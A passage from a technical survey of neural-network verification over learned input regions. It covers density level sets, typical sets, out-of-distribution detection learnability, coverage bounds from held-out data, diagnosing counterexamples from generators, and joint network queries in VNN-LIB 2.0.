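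Dola and colleagues also found failures within a learned distribution. They added the VAE's probability to DeepXplore's objective and kept only tests that the VAE accepted. From 200 starting images, this search found 29 to 56 failures per MNIST network, whereas DeepXplore alone found 1 to 29 that passed the same filter. As with some of DFV's properties, the narrower search found more relevant failures. Since VAEs accept some illegible digits, a few of these failures may still be false alarms.

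These counts don't measure how often the networks would fail in use, because the generators searched for failures and kept only those. But like the DroNet experiment, they show that excluding noise doesn't make a network safe.

### Repair, certification and security

An engineer repairing a network can usually give noise low priority. Static has no correct label to train on, although one can train the network to have low confidence on it. The motion-prediction results suggest that wrong labels can make a network worse. *Cats are not fish* (Berend, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports that taking the data distribution into account in both testing and retraining did up to 21.5% better than retraining without it. Invalid tests also waste the time of whoever examines them, and they can make testing look more thorough than it is. In one example from Dola and colleagues, invalid tests raised the share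 of neurons activated, a common measure of thoroughness, from 69% to 81%.

Even so, it is worth looking for a similar failure on a real input before discarding a counterexample. If the verifier checks Network B on the whole square, it might return (1, 0.85), where the output is 0.15. No working pair of sensors gives these readings, but the possible pair (0.95, 0.9) also produces an output of 0.15. About 56% of Network B's violations on the square lie off the strip, and they all have the same cause as those on it. Network A's violations have no similar failures on the strip. Running the verifier again on the strip distinguishes the two cases.

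Certification needs stronger grounds for ignoring a violation, because a certificate is a claim about every input the system may meet. The engineer has to show that the input can't reach the network, that a verified check rejects it, or that the system stays safe whatever the network outputs. It isn't enough that a person can't label the image, since a car must still act safely when glare blinds its camera. Rarity isn't enough either. If one frame in a million is corrupted, a camera that records 30 frames a second will produce a corrupted frame about every nine hours. But a false alarm on an input that can't occur may block the approval of a safe system, so a certifier has good reason to exclude such inputs once someone has justified the exclusion.

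In security, the training distribution doesn't predict what an attacker will send. Riccio and Tonella consider generators that change individual pixels more relevant to security than to ordinary testing, because such changes rarely occur without an attack unless a camera malfunctions. Whether static matters depends on what the attacker gains from it. Someone who can submit any image to a digit classifier gains little by getting static classified as a 5, because they could write a 5 instead. But a face-recognition lock that opens for some pattern of static has a serious fault, since a thief can display the pattern on a screen but can't produce the owner's face. If the thief can only hold things up to the lock's camera, the input region should contain every image the camera could record of them. This excludes many arrays of pixels but may include some that look like static.

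## Whether in-distribution inputs can be defined formally

Excluding noise from an input region requires deciding what counts as noise. We could do this for the two sensors because we know how sensors work. For photographs, the definition has to come from the data, and a verifier can't check whether an image is "of the kind that produced the training data". Researchers have proposed more precise definitions based on the support of the distribution, its density, its typical set or human judgement. To serve as an input region, a definition must determine whether each possible input is included, and an engineer must be able to apply it with a limited number of examples.

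### The support

The support of a distribution is roughly the set of inputs it can produce. More exactly, x belongs to the support if every ball around x has positive probability. The support would be an ideal region if real inputs had sharp limits, because it would contain all of them and no impossible inputs.

Engineers often model sensor errors with a normal distribution, which has no largest value, so the two readings can differ by more than the 0.05 that the strip allows. If each sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.01, this happens in about one in 2,500 pairs. The density at a difference of 1 is about 10^1086 times lower than at a difference of zero, but it is still positive, so the pair (1, 0) belongs to the support, as does every other pair in the square. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) makes the same point about photographs.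 Even the slightest normally distributed noise makes the density positive everywhere in pixel space, so CIFAR-10's photographs and SVHN's house numbers would have the same support.

An engineer can assume a largest possible error, as the strip does, but then this assumption determines which inputs lie inside.

Estimating the support from examples is also hard. The simplest estimate is the union of small balls around the examples. An L∞ ball of radius 0.05 is a cube with sides of 0.1, so covering the unit square takes 100 balls and covering a 10-dimensional unit cube takes 10^10. Images need fewer balls than their pixel count suggests, because they vary in far fewer independent ways. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) give the number of these ways, called the intrinsic dimension, as 13 or 15 for MNIST and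 26 or 11 for CIFAR-10, depending on the estimation method. If handwritten digits filled a 13-dimensional unit cube, covering them would still take 10^13 balls, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images. This is consistent with Geng and colleagues' finding that balls around the training images contain none of the test images.

Assuming a shape for the support can reduce the number of examples needed. If the support is convex, it contains the convex hull of the examples, so the hull can serve as an estimate of it. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that this estimate can fail badly even in two dimensions. Suppose a small share ε of real inputs lie inside a circle and the rest lie on it. The support is the whole disc, which is convex. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners,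 so it contains at most a share ε of real inputs. For photographs, the support isn't convex anyway, as the runway example showed.

### Density depends on the coordinates

A density level set works despite sensor noise, because the density at (1, 0) is far below any sensible threshold. But density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on how the input is represented.

Suppose a sensor measures the absolute temperature x of a hot surface, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with density 2x, so that high temperatures are more common. A different sensor measures the power the surface radiates, which is proportional to the fourth power of the temperature. Its reading, w = x⁴, contains the same information. By the change-of-variables formula, the density of w is

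> 2x / 4x³ = 1/(2x²)

which is highest for the coldest surfaces. The 50% level set for temperature contains every x above 0.71, but the 50% level set for power contains every x below 0.71. Two engineers who each asked for a proof over "the most likely half of the inputs" would check opposite halves of the same physical states. With 90% level sets, one would leave out the coldest tenth and the other the hottest.

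Another choice of coordinate removes all differences in density. The temperature's cumulative distribution function, the probability of a reading of at most x, is x². If the sensor reports u = x², the density of u is 2x / 2x = 1 everywhere, so no density threshold separates likely readings from unlikely ones. Le Lan and Dinh explain that a similar mapping exists in any number of dimensions under weak conditions. They also prove that recoding a single coordinate can give the points almost any densities. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary input and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. These results hold even for a perfect density model, so better training can't avoid them.

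Image files contain an arbitrary choice of this kind. Most store roughly the 1/2.2 power of the light intensity, but some store the intensity itself. For two plain grey images with stored values of 0.25 and 0.5, switching to intensity raises the density of the darker image relative to the lighter one by a factor of 2.3 for each number in the image. Over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is about 10^1110, although neither picture has changed. VeriFlow's constant determinant ensures that its latent level sets match those in pixel coordinates, but it doesn't justify choosing pixel coordinates.

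One remedy is to divide the density by that of a background distribution, which represents the inputs to exclude. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. An ordinary density threshold is the special case where the background is uniform over pixel space, so its samples look like static. This justifies the level set, because no other region with the same share of the learned distribution contains less static. To exclude other kinds of image, the engineer needs a different background and has to guess what those images look like.

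### Foreign images with a higher density than real ones

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether density models can recognise images from a data set they weren't trained on. They trained Glow, a flow model, on one data set and computed the densities it assigned to images from another. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each number in an image. Fewer bits mean a higher density.

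| Training images | Test images from the same set | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

The difference of 1.07 bits applies to each of the 3,072 numbers in the image, so the density of a typical house number was about 10^994 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.59 bits per number. A level set large enough to contain most real photographs would also contain these images, and a verifier could return one as a counterexample.

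The problem also appeared in VAEs and in PixelCNN, another kind of density model, and averaging five Glow models did not remove it. It is not symmetric, however, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than house numbers.

The most relevant test for verification used a flow with a constant Jacobian determinant. Nalisnick and colleagues kept only additive coupling layers and linear maps at each pixel position, which is close to VeriFlow's design, and the model still assigned higher density to the house numbers (SVHN) than to the CIFAR-10 photographs. They attribute this to the house numbers having similar average pixel values but less variation, with variances 11% to 21% lower in the three colour channels. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Making real photographs greyer, which also reduces their variance, raised their density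 too.

This explanation relies on a rough approximation, which predicts the same result for a constant-determinant Glow with any log-concave base distribution, including the Laplace, but doesn't cover the log-normal base in VeriFlow's robustness experiment. VeriFlow's statistical tests can't show whether the result holds for VeriFlow, because they use only real images of the digit being tested. Abu Zaid and colleagues also report that VeriFlow gave real images a higher likelihood than MACow, an earlier constant-determinant flow, in all 13 comparisons. This is evidence that VeriFlow fits the data better, but Glow also fitted its own data well and still gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood.

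### Explanations and the state of the problem in 2026

The result can occur even with a perfect model. If P is the distribution of real inputs, Q that of foreign ones and p the model's density, the average difference in log-density is

> E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how varied the inputs are. A negative total means that foreign inputs have the higher density on average. With a perfect model, the term KL(P‖p) is zero, and the total is negative whenever P's entropy exceeds Q's by more than KL(Q‖P). For example, let each coordinate be normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for real inputs and 0.5 for foreign ones. The foreign inputs then gain 3/8 in log-density per coordinate. In two dimensions this doubles their density, but in 3,072 dimensions it multiplies it by about 10^500.

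Some researchers blame the model instead, arguing that if no photograph in CIFAR-10 could be a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, so any higher value must be an estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh reply that this assumes the two distributions have disjoint supports, which even slight noise would prevent. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists estimation error among the competing explanations, along with the view that low-level features, which are similar across data sets, dominate the likelihood. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) reports that several kinds of density model rank simple images above complex ones, even after training on a single image, and that earlier studies have not settled why.

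Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to the house numbers. Once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, Glow separated them almost perfectly from real photographs. In practice, nobody knows beforehand which inputs are foreign, so Kim and Yoon compare each image with the training images, using features from a pretrained network, and add more noise when the match is poor. This corrected the ordering on ten pairs of data sets, but it worked about as well when they gave the flow the noise without the image. The pretrained network was therefore identifying the foreign images, and an input region defined this way would depend on that network's measure of similarity.

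The problem also occurs outside photographs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that artificially smoothed recordings of the brain's electrical activity had higher likelihoods than real ones. Completely flat channels, which a disconnected electrode might produce, also scored highly. Results for molecules are better. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025), likelihoods correctly ranked unfamiliar protein families on eight of nine data sets, but the paper still found likelihood alone insufficient. Proposed corrections include likelihood ratios and adjustments for image complexity. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes these corrections for reducing everything the model has learned to one or a few numbers.

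Density works best on tabular data. Kim and colleagues tested NICE, a flow with a constant determinant, on 47 tabular data sets. Its average AUC was 86%, the highest of the 14 methods they compared, and it did worse than guessing on only one data set, with an AUC of 47%. They attribute this to tabular data having fewer input variables, usually under 100, and weaker correlations between them. Reducing images to fewer dimensions helped less. With CIFAR-100 photographs as the real images and house numbers as the foreign ones, the AUC rose from 8% with 1,024 components to 35% with 30, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Level sets are therefore a more promising definition for network-traffic records than for photographs. But an AUC of 86% still means a random anomaly has a higher density than a random normal record about one time in seven.

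### The typical set

A blank image can have the highest probability density of any image and still almost never occur. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is about 10^70 times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But more than 10^290 sequences have exactly 600 heads, so nearly every run of 1,000 tosses has close to 600 heads, and nobody will ever see all heads. Likewise, the standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions is densest at the origin, but almost all vectors drawn from it lie about 10 away.

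The typical set leaves out such peaks. For a single input, it contains every x for which

> |log p(x) + H| ≤ ε

where −H is the average log-density. An input is atypical if its density is unusually low or unusually high. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose a test based on this idea and report that it detects the foreign images in several of the difficult cases.

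The typical set is less useful as an input region. In VeriFlow's latent space, it is a shell between two radii, which isn't convex, so a solver has to consider more cases. The shell also still includes the corners. In 100 dimensions, the vector (100, 0, …, 0) has exactly the average L1 norm of the Laplace distribution, so this corner counts as typical.

In low dimensions, the typical set can exclude the inputs with the highest density. In the two-sensor flow, density is highest at the readings (0.5, 0.5), but the typical set with ε = 1 excludes that pair and contains only 54% of the distribution. Typicality also depends on the coordinates. If the sensor reports u, whose density is the same everywhere, every reading is typical.

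### A person's judgement of meaning

Riccio and Tonella's test is whether someone who knows the domain can confidently label an image. This avoids the coordinate problem. The person looks at the picture, so it doesn't matter whether the file stores intensities or their 1/2.2 powers. The definition can also be made precise, for instance by defining the region as every image that at least 90% of trained assessors would recognise.

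Le Lan and Dinh give an example where this judgement and density disagree. They generate 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them shades of black. About one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The black pixels are spread over 1,000 times as much colour space as the white ones, so black and white have equal densities. (The paper gives the share of white pixels as 1001^−3, but equal densities require 1/1001.) The dark grey pixels are the anomalies according to density and typicality, but Le Lan and Dinh expect a viewer to choose the white ones, which is plausible, though they didn't test it.

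Human assessors cannot judge every image in a region, so an engineer has to train a network to imitate them. A verifier can then search for static that this network wrongly accepts. An image that is meaningful to people can also be outside the distribution, as a picture of a car is for an animal classifier. For many tabular inputs, people may not be able to tell real from unreal.

### Learning without negative examples

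An engineer who wants to learn the boundary of the real inputs usually has examples only from inside it, whereas a classifier that separates cats from dogs trains on examples of both. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when learning from one side is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 paper. Their learner trains only on real inputs and is then tested on a mixture of real and foreign ones. They call detection learnable if there is an algorithm whose error approaches the lowest possible for every pair of distributions under consideration as the number of examples grows.

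It has been proved that, in general, no algorithm can learn the best detector of foreign inputs from the training data if real and foreign inputs can overlap. Suppose that each input is a pair of readings from two sensors, and that foreign pairs come from a loose cable, which makes the second sensor always read 0. The best detector then accepts pairs that differ by 0.03 as real. Suppose instead that foreign pairs come from a badly calibrated sensor, which always reads 0.03 too low. If such faults are common, the best detector rejects many of those pairs. The training data contain no foreign pairs, so they are the same in both cases and an algorithm can't use them to tell which detector to choose.

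Detection isn't always learnable, even when the two kinds of input are separated. Fang and colleagues prove that in this case, detectors built from fully connected networks can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Images with 8 bits per number meet this condition, but CIFAR-10's format allows about 10^7398 of them. The guarantee may require examples of nearly all of them, so it has no practical value. The theory is more encouraging when foreign images have clearly different subjects and styles. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

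Garov and Chaudhuri disprove a conjecture from the 2022 paper and show that separation alone can be insufficient even if the learner may collect as many examples as it likes before stopping. If a share α of the inputs is foreign, no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every separated pair of distributions. With α = 10%, this limit is 9%, while a detector that accepts everything has an error of 10%. They then add assumptions that make detection possible:

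| Assumption | Region | Works with enough examples? | Can the number be fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign inputs are more than a known distance τ from real ones | Balls of radius τ around examples | Yes | If the real inputs also have a known maximum spread |
| Separate, and one of the densities changes smoothly at a known rate | Small balls, or areas of high estimated density | Yes | If the real inputs also have a known maximum spread |
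| Separate, and the real inputs have a convex support | Convex hull | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| Separate, and the real inputs have a convex support and a density | Convex hull | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

Images have a known maximum spread because pixel values are bounded. But the training images don't determine τ, and if τ is small, the number of balls can still be enormous.

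These theorems also guarantee less than a verifier needs. They limit how often a detector errs on a mixture of inputs, whereas a verifier searches the whole region for a single bad input. A detector that wrongly accepts one out-of-distribution image in a million would have an excellent error rate, but the verifier might return that image. Some noise may also come from neither distribution, and the theorems don't limit how much of that noise the region contains.

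### What generators add and leave out

A generator avoids the need for a formal definition by producing examples, but the resulting region can still be wrong. The region is over-inclusive if the generator has low precision (the share of its outputs that are realistic) and under-inclusive if it has low recall (the share of real inputs that it can produce).

Precision usually describes random outputs, so it can be misleading about the region as a whole. With c = 3, the two-sensor generator in DFV produces pairs that differ by up to 0.06. If we draw latent vectors at random from the latent square, 99% of the pairs lie on the real strip. But the strip contains only 83% of the region's area, and a verifier treats the other 17% the same way. If real pairs are spread evenly over the strip, recall is about 92%, because the generator can't reach the strip's ends.

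The evidence for images is rougher. Fijalkow and Gupta's check of generated digits suggests a precision of about 96% for random outputs, though precision could be much lower at the corners of DFV's cube. The DroNet results could reflect low precision in the VAE or low recall in the GAN.

Recall is harder to measure. A generator with 100 latent numbers produces a surface of at most 100 dimensions, and a photograph with independent noise in every pixel has essentially no chance of lying exactly on it, so recall is strictly zero. Researchers usually count a real image as covered if it is close enough to a generated one, which makes the result depend on the threshold they choose. They often measure distance in another network's embedding, and then the result also depends on that network.

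A flow model can produce any image from some latent vector, so its recall depends on how large a region the engineer chooses. Its weakness is precision. VeriFlow failed a radiality test, which suggests that its regions contain out-of-distribution inputs.

### An imperfect region or none

Abu Zaid and colleagues accept that restricting the inputs gives up any guarantee over the whole input space. Their proof covers the inputs to which a second network assigns a high likelihood. They don't claim to have found the one correct definition of an in-distribution input.

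The strongest support for this position is that a density threshold can exclude almost all static, even with a mediocre model, though it may also accept blank images and house numbers. On CIFAR-10, VeriFlow's reported likelihood corresponds to about 5.9 bits per dimension, assuming natural logarithms and pixel values between 0 and 1, which is much worse than Glow's 3.46. But probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(6 × 3,072) images can have a density that corresponds to 6 bits per dimension or fewer. That is less than one part in 10^1849 of all possible images. Uniformly random pixels need at least 8 bits per dimension on average under any model.

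The coordinate problem also matters less for a proof than for a detector. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a change of coordinates does not change the probability of a fixed set. A proof over the 90% level set for temperature and a proof over the 90% level set for power each cover 90% of the surfaces, but one excludes the coldest tenth and the other excludes the hottest. If overheating is the danger, the engineer should require the region to include the hottest surfaces, whatever their density.

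An engineer who knows where a network fails could abuse this freedom by choosing coordinates that give those inputs a low density, then reporting a proof over "the most likely 90%". An imperfect region is therefore defensible only if the engineer chooses it before seeing the verifier's results, or can justify later changes on other grounds. A region that includes too much is also easier to defend than one that includes too little, because someone can examine the input behind a false alarm, but the result won't reveal a real input that the region left out.

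## What a proof over a learned region says about real inputs

A proof doesn't reveal which real inputs its region leaves out, but an engineer can estimate how many there are, and this limits how often the property can fail in use. Suppose a verifier has proved the property for every input in R. Any input that breaks it must then lie outside R, so for a real input x

> Pr(f(x) breaks the property) ≤ Pr(x is outside R) = 1 − coverage

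The two sides are equal only if the network fails on every real input outside the region. For Network B, the region where its neuron is off contains 86% of real pairs spread evenly over the strip, so the bound is 14%, while the true failure rate is about 9%. The box between 0.4 and 0.6 contains 18% of them, so its bound is 82%, which is nearly useless.

The bound also determines how large the region must be. Even with a perfect density model, a 90% level set leaves out a tenth of real inputs, and the network could fail on all of them despite the proof. Guaranteeing at most one failure in a thousand requires 99.9% coverage, and a region that large extends far into the tail, where training examples are scarce.

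### Measuring coverage on held-out inputs

Nobody knows the coverage exactly, but real inputs kept out of training can limit the error. Let p be the probability that a real input falls outside R. If we draw n independent real inputs, the probability that they all fall inside is

> (1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn)

If p were larger than ln(1/δ)/n, this probability would be less than δ. So when all n inputs do fall inside, we can state with confidence 1 − δ that

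> p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n

For 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the limit is 0.3%. Combined with the first bound, this means that the property fails on at most 0.3% of real inputs. Showing that it fails on at most one in a million would take about three million inputs. If some inputs fall outside, the binomial distribution gives a weaker limit:

| Held-out inputs outside R, out of 1,000 | Limit on p at 95% confidence |
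|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 11.7% |

The engineer must fix R before seeing the held-out inputs. If they instead took R to be the union of tiny balls around 1,000 held-out images, all 1,000 would lie inside and the formula would still give 0.3%, although R would contain almost no other real images. R may depend on the training data, the network and even earlier verification results, as long as none of these depends on the held-out inputs. If the engineer prepares m regions and chooses between them after seeing the held-out inputs, the formula must use δ/m instead of δ. With 20 regions, the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. VeriFlow's recalibration uses held-out images to set the radius, so this formula needs a second set of images.

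The inputs must also be independent. A thousand consecutive frames from a 30-frame-per-second camera cover only 33 seconds of one drive, so they provide little evidence about other roads.

An engineer could get the same 0.3% without a proof, by running the network on the 1,000 held-out inputs and finding no violations. This test never gives a worse limit than the coverage bound, because every violation lies outside R, where the network may still handle many inputs correctly. The proof adds a guarantee for every input in R, however that input arose, so neither an attacker nor a change in the mix of inputs can produce a violation there. A run-time monitor can also check whether the current input lies in R.

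The limit on p applies only while conditions stay the same. If 1,000 pairs from two working sensors all lie on the strip, p is at most 0.3%, but once a cable comes loose, nearly every pair may lie off the strip. If no set of inputs gains more than t in probability, the limit becomes ln(1/δ)/n + t, but the engineer rarely knows t in advance.

We also can't use held-out inputs to measure how much noise R contains. The space of all possible images, including noise, contains every held-out image, so it would get a perfect score on this test. Noise in R makes a proof harder to find, but it doesn't weaken a proof that succeeds.

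### The thin surface of generated images

Toledo and colleagues note that a generator with few latent numbers can produce only an infinitesimal part of the space of images. A real photograph practically never lies exactly in that part. A proof over 99.99% of latent vectors therefore covers 99.99% of what the generator produces, but its coverage of real photographs is zero and the upper bound on their failure rate is 100%.

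The two sensors show how to close the gap. Suppose a generator has one latent number z and sets both readings to 0.5 + 0.15·z. Its outputs lie on the line x1 = x2, whereas real readings nearly always differ slightly. The engineer can add a tolerance ε around each output and ask for a proof that

> f(G(z) + e) satisfies P for every z in the latent region and every e with |eᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

With ε = 0.025, the region contains pairs that differ by up to 0.05. It fills the width of the strip of real pairs along the part of the line that the generator can reach, and adds no unreal pairs except perhaps at the ends.

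This works less well for images, because the tolerance lets every pixel change independently. At ε = 0.1, the region includes each generated digit with added noise of up to 25 grey levels per pixel in either direction. Even that tolerance may be too small to include real digits. If a blurry decoder draws the edge of a stroke at half brightness where the real image has a white pixel, ε must be at least 0.5. At that tolerance, as with balls of the same radius, the property can hold for at most one digit.

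An engineer can exclude some of this noise by also limiting the total change. If the absolute changes to a 784-pixel image can add up to at most 10, ten pixels can switch between black and white, or all 784 can change by about 0.013. Like VeriFlow's diamond, this limit needs only linear conditions. It suits small differences at a few edges better than a change in lighting, which affects every pixel.

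The tolerance also makes the proof much larger. It raises the number of unknowns the verifier has to consider from two to 786 for a clothing-image generator with two latent numbers, and from 512 to 40,512 for the drone images. A verifier can divide a two-dimensional latent square into small cells, but it can't do this for hundreds of pixels.

Sometimes a safety margin makes a second proof unnecessary. On the line x1 = x2, the input to Network A's ReLU is −0.5. Moving each reading by ε raises that input by at most 2ε, so the output stays within 0.1 for any tolerance ε up to 0.3. A similar calculation for an image network has to add up possible changes over thousands of pixels, which usually gives a tolerance too small to be useful.

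To measure coverage with a tolerance, the engineer has to check whether each held-out image lies within ε of the surface. They can start from the VAE's encoding of the image and adjust z to bring G(z) closer. If they find a suitable z, the image is inside. If they don't, it may still be inside, but counting it as outside keeps the bound valid. A flow model avoids the gap, but the verifier then has to handle as many latent dimensions as the image has.

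### Finding the cause of a counterexample

When a verifier returns a latent vector z that breaks the property, the fault may lie in the network, the generator or the verifier. The engineer can check the verifier by running z through the generator and the network with ordinary software. If the violation disappears, it came from rounding or a bug. In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN. An incorrect proof is harder to detect because there is no single input to rerun.

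The engineer should next look at the generated image without knowing the network's answer. Toledo and colleagues describe counterexamples such as a sandal apparently printed on a shirt, and suggest that generators with more latent dimensions produce such images more often. A strange answer for one of these images is little evidence of how the classifier handles real clothes. The engineer should also check how far z lies from the origin, because decoders are unreliable in the corners of the latent cube.

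If the image looks real, the engineer can test the network on real images that resemble it, such as held-out photographs with encodings close to z. A failure on one of these shows that the network is at fault. If the network handles them all correctly, the cause remains uncertain. The generated image may contain an artefact that people can't see, or it may represent a real case missing from the held-out data.

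Trying another generator helps too. Toledo and colleagues tested 90 VAEs with the same clothing classifier and the same 20 properties. PGD found violations in 866 to 1,306 of 1,500 attempts, depending on the number of latent dimensions. Among the VAEs with eight latent dimensions, those with one hidden layer led to more violations than those with more layers. Their images were also less realistic, with a median similarity score of 0.58 compared with 0.79 for four layers. Since the classifier was the same, some of the extra violations probably came from unrealistic images. But the deeper decoders may also have left out difficult but real images, and Toledo and colleagues suspect that extra layers narrow the range of images.

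They also argue that if a property holds with the generator but fails without it, the counterexamples are probably invalid. This argument is weak for their 24-neuron decoder, which can't produce images of most real clothes and so may miss real violations.

An engineer can sometimes check a conditional generator's images independently. In the competition's cGAN set, camera geometry predicts how wide a vehicle should look at the requested distance. Measuring the vehicle's width in the image can show whether the generator or the network that estimates distance is wrong, although the measurement is imprecise in images only 32 or 64 pixels wide. The network that estimates distance also scores how real the image looks. An engineer could restrict the property to images with high scores, but the scores are not independent evidence because the same network was the discriminator trained against the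 generator.

Two faults can also cancel out and produce a misleading proof. If the generator draws every vehicle 2 metres too close and the second network overestimates every distance by 2 metres, the property holds. A controller using the second network would still misjudge real distances, so the engineer needs to test each network separately on real images.

### Verifying joined networks

Until 2026, the competition's specification language, VNN-LIB 1.0, allowed only one network with one input and one output, so engineers had to merge the generator and the network under test into a single file to verify them together. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file differs from the files that run in deployment. Merging also prevents a solver from sharing bounds between two copies of the same network. The property for the competition's taxiway controller compares the network's output with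 two of its inputs, the aircraft's position and heading. The language couldn't express this comparison, so the property's proposers had to add connections that carry these inputs through to the output.

VNN-LIB 2.0 keeps each network in its own file, and the query states how they connect. For the two-sensor generator from DFV, with c = 3 and a tolerance of 0.01, the query reads as follows after a line that gives the version:

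```
(declare-network G
  (declare-input Z float32 [2])
  (declare-output GX float32 [2]))
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (and (>= Z[0] -3.0) (<= Z[0] 3.0)))
(assert (and (>= Z[1] -3.0) (<= Z[1] 3.0)))
(assert (<= (- X[0] GX[0]) 0.01))
(assert (<= (- GX[0] X[0]) 0.01))
(assert (<= (- X[1] GX[1]) 0.01))
(assert (<= (- GX[1] X[1]) 0.01))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.1))
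```

The four lines before the last keep the network's input X within 0.01 of the generator's output GX. Each line compares single numbers, so a 784-pixel image needs 1,568 such lines, which a script can write. All the network files must use the same version of the ONNX operator set, which defines the operations they contain. If the engineer writes "real" instead of "float32", the solver may ignore rounding errors.

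The new version also lets a query declare that two networks are identical. VeriFlow's robustness property needs this because the property involves running the classifier on both a generated image and an altered copy. A query can also constrain a hidden layer, which is necessary for regions based on activations.

Tools so far only partly support version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that every problem set in the main track came in both versions, and that tools used version 1.0 when they couldn't read something in version 2.0. The main track included the sets with generators, so tools could still treat each pair as one merged network. Four of the six sets in a smaller track exist only in version 2.0. Two of those four contain a single network each and the other two use ACAS Xu networks, so none of them tests an image generator as a separate network. α,β-CROWN had the highest score on all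 six sets, but that doesn't show how many problems it solved.

The sizes handled so far vary widely:

| Joined networks | Size | Numbers that vary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFV, clothes | Decoder with 24 hidden neurons and a small classifier | 2 | 25 proofs |
| VeriFlow, digit 0 | Flow with one coupling block and a two-layer classifier | 784 latent numbers and 784 pixels | Proof over less than 1% of the intended region |
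| Slanted digits, 2026 competition | 342,000 to 855,000 parameters | 8 | All 72 problems settled |
| Vehicle images, 2026 competition | 500,000 to 68 million parameters | 5 | 20 of 21 problems settled |

Falsifiers can handle larger generators than the 2021 and 2026 experiments might suggest. Toledo and colleagues ran PGD on DroNet with a GAN of 3.84 million neurons, and the median search took 259 seconds, compared with 321 without the GAN. Verification is harder and may require a simpler generator than the one that best fits the data. Abu Zaid and colleagues used five coupling blocks for MNIST and ten for CIFAR-10 to measure how well VeriFlow fits images, but only one in their robustness proof.

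The vehicle problems are manageable despite their large networks because only five numbers vary, each within a small range. If each range were a tenth of the full one, covering the whole latent region would take 100,000 proofs. At the competition's average limit of 17 minutes per problem, this could take one machine more than three years, though many machines could share the work. Every proof would also have to succeed, but 12 of the 20 settled problems had counterexamples. Even if they all did succeed, the proofs would cover only a five-dimensional surface. Adding a tolerance to include real photographs would give the verifier more than a thousand unknowns, even for the smallest images.
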